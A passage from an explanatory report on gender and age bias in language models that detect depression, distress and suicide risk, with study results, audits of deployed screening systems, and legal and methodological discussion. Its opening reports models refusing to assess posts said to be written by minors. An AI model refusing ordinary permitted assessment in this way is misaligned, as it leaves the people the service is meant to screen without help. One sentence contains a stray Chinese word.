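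They describe the refusals as inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias. The distinction matters little for a service that screens teenagers' messages, because a refusal leaves the teenager without an assessment. The problem also depended on the task, since the same two models did slightly better on the Reddit posts when told that the author was a minor.

How fair GPT-4.1 appears depends on the fairness measure. On the Reddit posts, its F1 fell by 2.4 points when the prompt described the author as male and by 2.3 when it described the author as female, so the model treated the two genders almost identically. Its fairness score on this dataset was still only 0.10 out of 1, the lowest of the eight models, because the score measures how far results move from those of a prompt with no demographic attribute.

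In both tasks, the model identifies why someone is distressed, not whether they have a condition. A model could do this equally well for men and women and still miss depression more often in men.

### Posts from men's and women's forums

Tests on real groups are rarer. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, took about 200 posts from each of six subreddits, including r/AskMen, r/TwoXChromosomes (a forum for women), r/daddit (for fathers) and r/Mommit (for mothers). People recruited from the matching group, such as men for r/AskMen, rated each post as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or greater distress. The researchers combined at least four ratings per post into a label and compared the models' answers with that label. The table shows F1 averaged over the three levels for the models and for the typical individual rater.

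| | r/AskMen | r/TwoXChromosomes | r/daddit | r/Mommit | r/NonBinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.582 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.647 | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.594 | 0.615 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.540 | 0.560 | 0.569 |
| Typical rater | 0.541 | 0.529 | 0.588 | 0.541 | 0.558 |

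GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on r/AskMen than on r/TwoXChromosomes, and Claude Opus 4 did worse. With 200 posts per forum, a difference of less than about 0.1 could be due to chance, so only Gemini's gap is close to convincing. The study is one of the few with results for a non-binary community, where these models did no worse than elsewhere.

Smaller open models showed a clearer pattern. They rated distress too high in at least 40% of the posts from r/TwoXChromosomes, r/NonBinary and r/Veterans, but in only 27% of those from r/AskMen. They rated it too low in 12% of the r/AskMen posts, the highest share for any forum. Sherman and colleagues similarly found that classifiers flagged too many women as depressed.

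Aquilina and colleagues also told the open models which community a post came from and asked them to take its perspective. The models then overestimated distress less often in every forum but underestimated it more often. For r/AskMen, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% while underestimates rose from 12% to 18%, so total errors increased. For r/TwoXChromosomes, underestimates rose by nine percentage points. A screening service that used such prompts would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress.

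The forums are only a rough substitute for gender because anyone can post in them, and the forums differ in topic. Men labelled the men's posts and women labelled the women's, so the two groups of raters may have applied different standards. The labels describe how distressed a post seems, not whether its author has a diagnosis. The study does not compare age groups.

### Clinical interviews as a comparison

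Two studies outside social media used data from real people whose gender was known. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias and colleagues tested models on transcripts of 186 clinical interviews, 85 with women and 101 with men, using questionnaire results as labels. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini included one labelled interview. The table compares GPT-4o-mini with Mental-RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the interviews. The false positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

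| | True positive rate, men | Women | False positive rate, men | Women | Balanced accuracy, men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 39% | 53% | 5% | 8% | 0.666 | 0.725 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group loss | 73% | 82% | 32% | 35% | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 74% | 81% | 36% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, list of language cues | 80% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
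| GPT-4o-mini, cues and ethical framing | 78% | 81% | 38% | 27% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini had less gender bias than Mental-RoBERTa, a结论 that depends on their version of equalized odds, which compares only true positive rates. The gap in balanced accuracy between women and men, however, grew from 0.06 with Mental-RoBERTa to 0.10 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini found many more of the men with depression, but it also wrongly flagged about seven times as many of the men without it.

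Training with the worst-group loss reduces the error of whichever group the model currently handles worst at each step, instead of the average error. With this loss, the gap in balanced accuracy shrank to 0.03 and the model found far more cases in both groups, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the people without depression.

Some of this change probably came from the data. The reported precision figures imply that the researchers scored the corrected model on a balanced sample with 19 people in each combination of gender and diagnosis. Half of that sample had depression, compared with 23% of all participants. A model trained on such a sample would tend to flag more people whatever its loss function. Training the original model on the same balanced sample would show what the worst-group loss adds.

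The prompt with ethical framing told GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. The gap in true positive rates was 3 percentage points with this prompt and 7 with the plain one. The p-values for the first two prompts were 0.070 and 0.088, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, although the paper describes the gap as statistically significant until the ethical framing was added. With three labelled interviews in the prompt, the gap was only 2 points even without ethical framing, partly because the model found 71% of the women with depression instead of 81%.

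Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used 555 interviews about stressful experiences, with 278 women and 276 men. Of the participants, 346 were aged 18 to 44, 167 were 45 to 64, and 40 were 65 or over. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms, and clinicians made the diagnoses in separate structured interviews. The table shows the share of participants each model classified correctly for depression.

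| Model | Men | Women | 18–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87% | 82% | 85% | 86% | 83% |

All five models were more accurate for men, but different base rates of depression in men and women might explain this. Only 81 participants had depression, so always answering "no" would be right for 85% of all participants, making it at least as accurate as four of the five models. If 54 of the 81 were women, always answering "no" would be right for 90% of the men and 81% of the women. True and false positive rates for each sex would show whether the models detect depression better in men.

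Zhu and colleagues found no consistent pattern by age across the conditions. For PTSD, though, all five models were 14 to 20 percentage points less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults, a difference too large to be due to chance. Base rates may again be responsible, since PTSD in the United States is most common in late middle age. Only 40 people were over 65, so the results for that group are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

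Both interview studies tested GPT-4o mini. It was more accurate for women in one and for men in the other, so a gender difference found for a model in one set of interviews may not hold for the same model in another.

### Which models these studies cover

The newest models these studies tested on mental health posts are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all released in 2025. Keough used two slightly newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, but did not give them posts to read. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and small open models from 2024 or earlier. These results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models may detect conditions more accurately, and changes in safety training could remove refusals about minors or create new ones.

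No published study seems to have tested current models on social media users whose age and gender are both known. Kelley and colleagues have suitable data for such a test, with tweets, questionnaire scores, age and gender for 1,006 adults. If the participants' consent allows it, researchers could give a current model each person's tweets three times, first with no description of the author, then with the true gender and age, and finally with a false gender or age. The first run would show whether the model works equally well for the real groups, and the other two would show how much a stated gender or age changes its answers.

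## What studies and deployed systems report, and the dispute over inferring gender and age

Kelley and colleagues knew the gender and age of everyone in their sample, but did not break down their model's errors by either. Most researchers in this field leave out such results, and they often leave out the participants' gender and age as well.

### How often studies report gender, age and results by group

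Straw and Callison-Burch (2020) read 52 articles on language processing in mental health for *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*. Eight discussed how people's identity affects the language they use, and two of those included a table of demographic features. None gave results separately for demographic groups. Only one considered whether the people who label the training data might be biased.

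A larger review, *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026), covers 201 studies from the following years, 2019 to 2024. Two thirds of them used social media or online forums. The review's definition of language models is broad enough to include BERT and related models, which most of the studies used.

| Reported in the paper | Share of the 201 studies |
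|---|---|
| Number of posts or other documents | 85.6% |
| Number of participants | 39.3% |
| Participants' ages | 17.4% |
| Participants' sex or gender | 15.9% |
| Any discussion of group fairness | 2.5% |

The last row represents five papers, and only some give results by group. At least three report results by sex or gender, including two about depression in cancer patients, and at least one reports results by age. An increase from none of 52 papers to at most five of 201 could be due to chance.

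The missing participant counts are a more basic problem. Ten thousand posts might come from 5,000 people or from 50, and without knowing which, a reader cannot judge how certain any result is. Researchers do discuss bias, but mostly in the data as a whole. Sixty of the papers discuss having too few cases or too few controls, and 52 mention that their samples may not represent the target population. One member of the review team extracted most of this information, so it may contain mistakes.

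Bleuze and colleagues' review stops at 2024. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to 2026, but it includes only 18 studies, all of which used psychological variables to detect suicide risk. Eight reported basic demographics. This share is higher partly because several teams recruited and surveyed participants. In the studies that reported gender, women were usually the majority, making up 63% to 100% of the sample. The smallest studies had 52 participants. If 63% were women, a sample of that size would include 19 men, only some of them at risk. García-Martínez and colleagues rated 13 of the studies at high risk of bias, five at unclear risk and none at low risk.

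Public health research beyond mental health also often neglects fairness. Of the 35 studies in *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), 31 never mention fairness and none reports errors by subgroup. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) lists more than 24 datasets from other sources that include gender and age, so a lack of data isn't always the reason. Some researchers use this information to choose matched controls, which is rare in social media research. Others add it to the classifier's inputs and often report better performance, but average performance can improve even if only the larger group benefits.

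### What deployed systems disclose

Facebook has used a classifier since 2017 to find posts that suggest a risk of suicide. Human reviewers look at the posts it selects and decide whether to offer support or, in urgent cases, contact emergency services. An audit of such a system has to include the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of at-risk women and 80% of at-risk men, but the reviewers act on 90% of those women and 70% of those men. Help would then reach 72% of the at-risk women and 56% of the at-risk men, even though the classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

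Bark scans children's messages and online accounts for signs of danger, including self-harm, and alerts parents or schools. Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly sell monitoring software to schools. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey investigated all four companies and reported in 2022 that none had tried to determine whether its software disproportionately flagged students from marginalised groups. The companies may have done so since. Calculating error rates for each group would require knowing which students were at risk, as well as which were flagged.

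OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT's users. Its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals it uses, including the general topics people talk about, the times of day when they use the service and how long the account has existed. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company applies the under-18 safeguards when it is unsure. This should reduce the number of teenagers treated as adults and increase the number of adults treated as teenagers, but neither document gives the rate of either error, overall or by gender.

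The only available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by the news site The Decoder, that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. Even if this is right, the rate could be higher among teenagers in distress, who may be awake at unusual hours or ask about unusual topics. For example, if a tenth of minors were in distress and the system misclassified 30% of them and 10% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 12%.

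OpenAI could not easily measure these errors from users' verified ages. An adult placed in the teen version has a reason to verify, but a 16-year-old treated as an adult does not, so the records would show many misclassified adults and very few misclassified teenagers. Correcting a mistake also requires adults to give up some privacy by handing over more personal details, such as a selfie video or an official ID, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

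ChatGPT also looks for signs of distress. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes safety notifications to parents with linked accounts in "limited high-risk situations" and announces new ones about eating disorders. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how well its models respond to under-18 users on such subjects, but the announcement does not report how often the alerts miss a teenager in danger or raise a false alarm. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, ask for the rate of missed alerts and the time alerts take to reach parents.

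Outside testers have since found some failures. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. The parent received no alert, even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or about hiding an eating disorder. A few staged conversations are not enough to estimate how often the system fails to send an alert, but repeating each one with the user described as a boy or a girl, and as 13 or 17, could show whether the stated gender or age affects the alerts.

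False alarms are just as important to measure, because serious risk is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector found 80% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only 11% of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.5%, 19% would be correct. If the 1% rate applied to girls and the 0.5% rate to boys, a difference of only half a percentage point would mean that girls were wrongly flagged at twice the rate of boys.

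OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that answers were equally good whatever gender a user's name suggested, and that differences reflecting harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases. The study did not test the detection of distress or age.

Outsiders can check age estimates based on faces more easily than those based on behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face-based software and measures its false positive rate, its false negative rate and differences between demographic groups. Nothing technical prevents someone from testing behaviour-based estimates in the same way, although the tester would need account histories from people of known age. More companies now rely on behaviour-based estimates. YouTube has a system similar to ChatGPT's, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, and TechRepublic's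 *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts in Australia. That figure shows the scale of enforcement but not how many of the blocked users were really under 16.

### Legal rules on health inferences and bias checks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places health information in a special category that organisations may use only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this category includes sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, and in 2023 that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A depression flag inferred from posts therefore very likely counts as health data, even if it is wrong. Gender and age are ordinary personal data, so an auditor needs a lawful reason to infer them, but the diagnosis labels are harder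 to justify.

The EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. A classifier sold as a tool for diagnosing depression would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, while a platform's own screening of posts might not. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the permission to use special-category data to other AI systems.

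The two other EU laws closest to this subject do not require error rates by gender or age. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, but only from biometric data such as faces and voices, so the ban does not cover software that reads students' messages. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and error for automated content moderation, broken down by official EU language.

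HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but not to most social media companies. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, also covers health information that a company infers from other data. Neither law requires companies to test their classifiers for bias.

### Arguments over inferring gender and age

The main argument for inferring gender and age is that nobody can compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Platforms and schools already use mental health inference systems, so waiting for better data leaves current users unprotected.

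This argument depends on how accurate the inferred labels are. Labeling errors can create a false gap or hide a real one, and a company could then cite a flawed audit as evidence that its system is fair. Inference can reliably reveal a disparity only if someone has measured the estimator's errors on similar users.

To measure those errors, researchers need some users whose gender and age they know, but a small sample of these users is not enough to audit the classifier. A survey of 300 users would include about 30 with a condition that affects one in ten, far too few to compare true positive rates between groups. If researchers chose the 300 so that half had the condition, they could estimate the gender estimator's error rates fairly well for both cases and controls, and then apply a correction to thousands of users with inferred labels.

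The main argument against inference is that it creates a second sensitive profile. An audit file links each person's gender and age to a diagnosis, and those three facts can be enough to identify someone, according to research cited in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026). The paper illustrates how quickly details narrow the possibilities with the example that about 170 million women live in the United States, but only about 11 million of them play tennis. Someone who writes about depression under a pseudonym may have chosen not to reveal their gender or age.

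An auditor can reduce this risk by labelling only a sample of users, counting the errors and deleting the labels, but then nobody can check the audit afterwards. The objection is also weaker for age than for gender on services that already estimate age to protect minors. But those estimates only separate minors from adults, so they would not help test whether a classifier works for people over 60.

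Misgendering is more serious when the label affects the person, as it would if a platform applied a different threshold to each gender. This is a strong reason to allow inferred gender in audits but not in decisions about individuals.

Gender estimators with two categories exclude non-binary people, however accurate they are. Asking people their gender would identify them, but a general sample would include very few. If 2% of 300 people with depression were non-binary, that would be six people. Even if a classifier detected depression in all six, its true positive rate for non-binary people in general could still be as low as 61%. Researchers would have to recruit non-binary people specifically, or work with a community such as r/NonBinary, as Aquilina and colleagues did.

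The final objection is that advertisers or harassers could use the same information to target people. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a Facebook document for advertisers that described detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. Companies can do this without a fairness audit, so banning inference in audits would not prevent it. But a company that creates accurate age and gender labels for an audit could later use them for something else, unless a law or contract forbids it.

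### Alternatives to inference

Auditors can avoid inferring gender and age by using only what people state publicly. These labels are usually correct, but people with a mental health condition may be more likely to state them. In Yazdavar and colleagues' Twitter data, 21% of the depressed users had stated their age, compared with 5% of the controls. Restricting an audit to these users would raise the share with depression from 45% to 77%, which would make the classifier look more precise than it is. The error rates would also be misleading if people who state their age write more openly about their feelings than people who don't.

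A panel of volunteers who share their posts, gender, age and answers to a clinical questionnaire would provide the best labels for both the groups and the condition. The panel would have to be large, because an audit needs about 290 cases per group to detect a 10-point gap reliably. If 10% of men have depression, that means about 2,900 men. In the study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, about one in ten of the patients approached agreed to take part and could log in to Facebook. At that rate, researchers would have to approach about 28,000 men. Owen and colleagues suggest that platforms could invite users to donate posts to research as they publish them, which would reach more people, though perhaps mainly people who are more open.

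Researchers can also publish only group totals, not labels for individuals. One project in Owen and colleagues' review inferred the gender, ethnicity and location of 48,000 random US Twitter users to track mental health across the population. Totals can show which groups a classifier flags more often, but not why. Suppose it flags 12% of women and 8% of men. About 9% of the women and 4% of the men could be ill, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups. Or 6% of each group could be ill, with the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of about 8% for women and 3% for men. Only the second case violates equalized odds, but the totals are the same in both.

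Under separate custody, the company that runs the classifier never sees the group labels. It sends each test user's prediction under a random code to an independent organisation, which already holds the user's gender, age and diagnosis under the same code and returns only a table of errors by group. ChatGPT's age checks separate some information in this way. The verification company Persona sees the ID or selfie, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth or an estimated age. In a mental health audit, however, the independent organisation would hold the combination of details that can identify people, so it would need strong security and no stake in the data. Separate custody also would not correct mistakes in labels that came from an estimator.

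For a new audit, a consenting panel with separate custody is probably the best choice if there is funding for it. Inferring gender and age is easier to defend for existing datasets and very large platforms, provided that a surveyed subsample shows how often the inferred labels are wrong.

### What a usable report contains

The table gives an invented example of the figures readers need from an audit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last two rows come from a survey of some of the same users.

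| | Labelled women | Labelled men |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the condition | 300 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% (75–84%) | 70% (61–77%) |
| Users without the condition | 600 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 10% (8–13%) | 6% (4–8%) |
| Correct gender labels, users with the condition | 98% | 93% |
| Correct gender labels, users without it | 95% | 96% |

The counts of cases and controls, which must refer to people rather than posts, let readers see how far the test differs from real use. In this test, 80% of the flagged women and 67% of the flagged men have the condition. In a population where 10% of women and 5% of men have it, the same error rates would lower these shares to 47% and 38%. Without the counts, readers might expect far fewer false alarms than the classifier would produce.

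A report needs both error rates because a single score can hide either kind of mistake. Cao and colleagues found that many depression studies relied on accuracy even though they had far fewer cases than controls. In the eRisk gambling collection, a classifier that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The true positive rate alone is also inadequate, because a classifier can score perfectly by flagging everyone.

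The intervals keep readers from mistaking a chance difference for a real one, or a small observed gap for proof of fairness. The table shows a 10-point gap in true positive rates, but the actual gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. Researchers should calculate the intervals from the number of test users, not the number of training runs.

Readers also need to know where the group labels came from and how often they are wrong. If the labelling errors in the table are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the true gap is about 11 points, so mislabelling hardly matters. The report should give label accuracy separately for cases and controls, because the two can differ widely. It should also state whether the labels came from the same posts that the classifier read, because that makes the two sets of errors more likely to be related.

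How researchers choose and count controls can change the results even if the classifier stays the same. A report should say whether the controls are random users or people who discuss the condition, whether researchers matched them by age or gender, and whether anyone checked them for undiagnosed illness. Otherwise readers may attribute a gap to the classifier when it comes from the comparison group. For scores that depend on false alarms, such as F1, the report should also state which controls count towards each gender's score.

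A classifier's error rates change with its threshold, so an audit at a threshold that balances misses and false alarms would not describe an alert system that contacts parents only in extreme cases. Researchers should state how they chose the threshold. If they picked the one that worked best on the test users, the error rates will look lower than they would be for new people.

A classifier can miss more cases in some combinations of gender and age even when results by gender and by age each look equal. Suppose it detects 90% of cases among young women, 60% among older women, 60% among young men and 90% among older men, with 100 cases in each group. The true positive rate is then 75% for women, men, younger users and older users alike, so the disparity shows only when the four groups are reported separately. Where a group has very few people, the report should merge neighbouring age bands,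 because a rate based on nine men, for example, is unreliable and the men might be identifiable.
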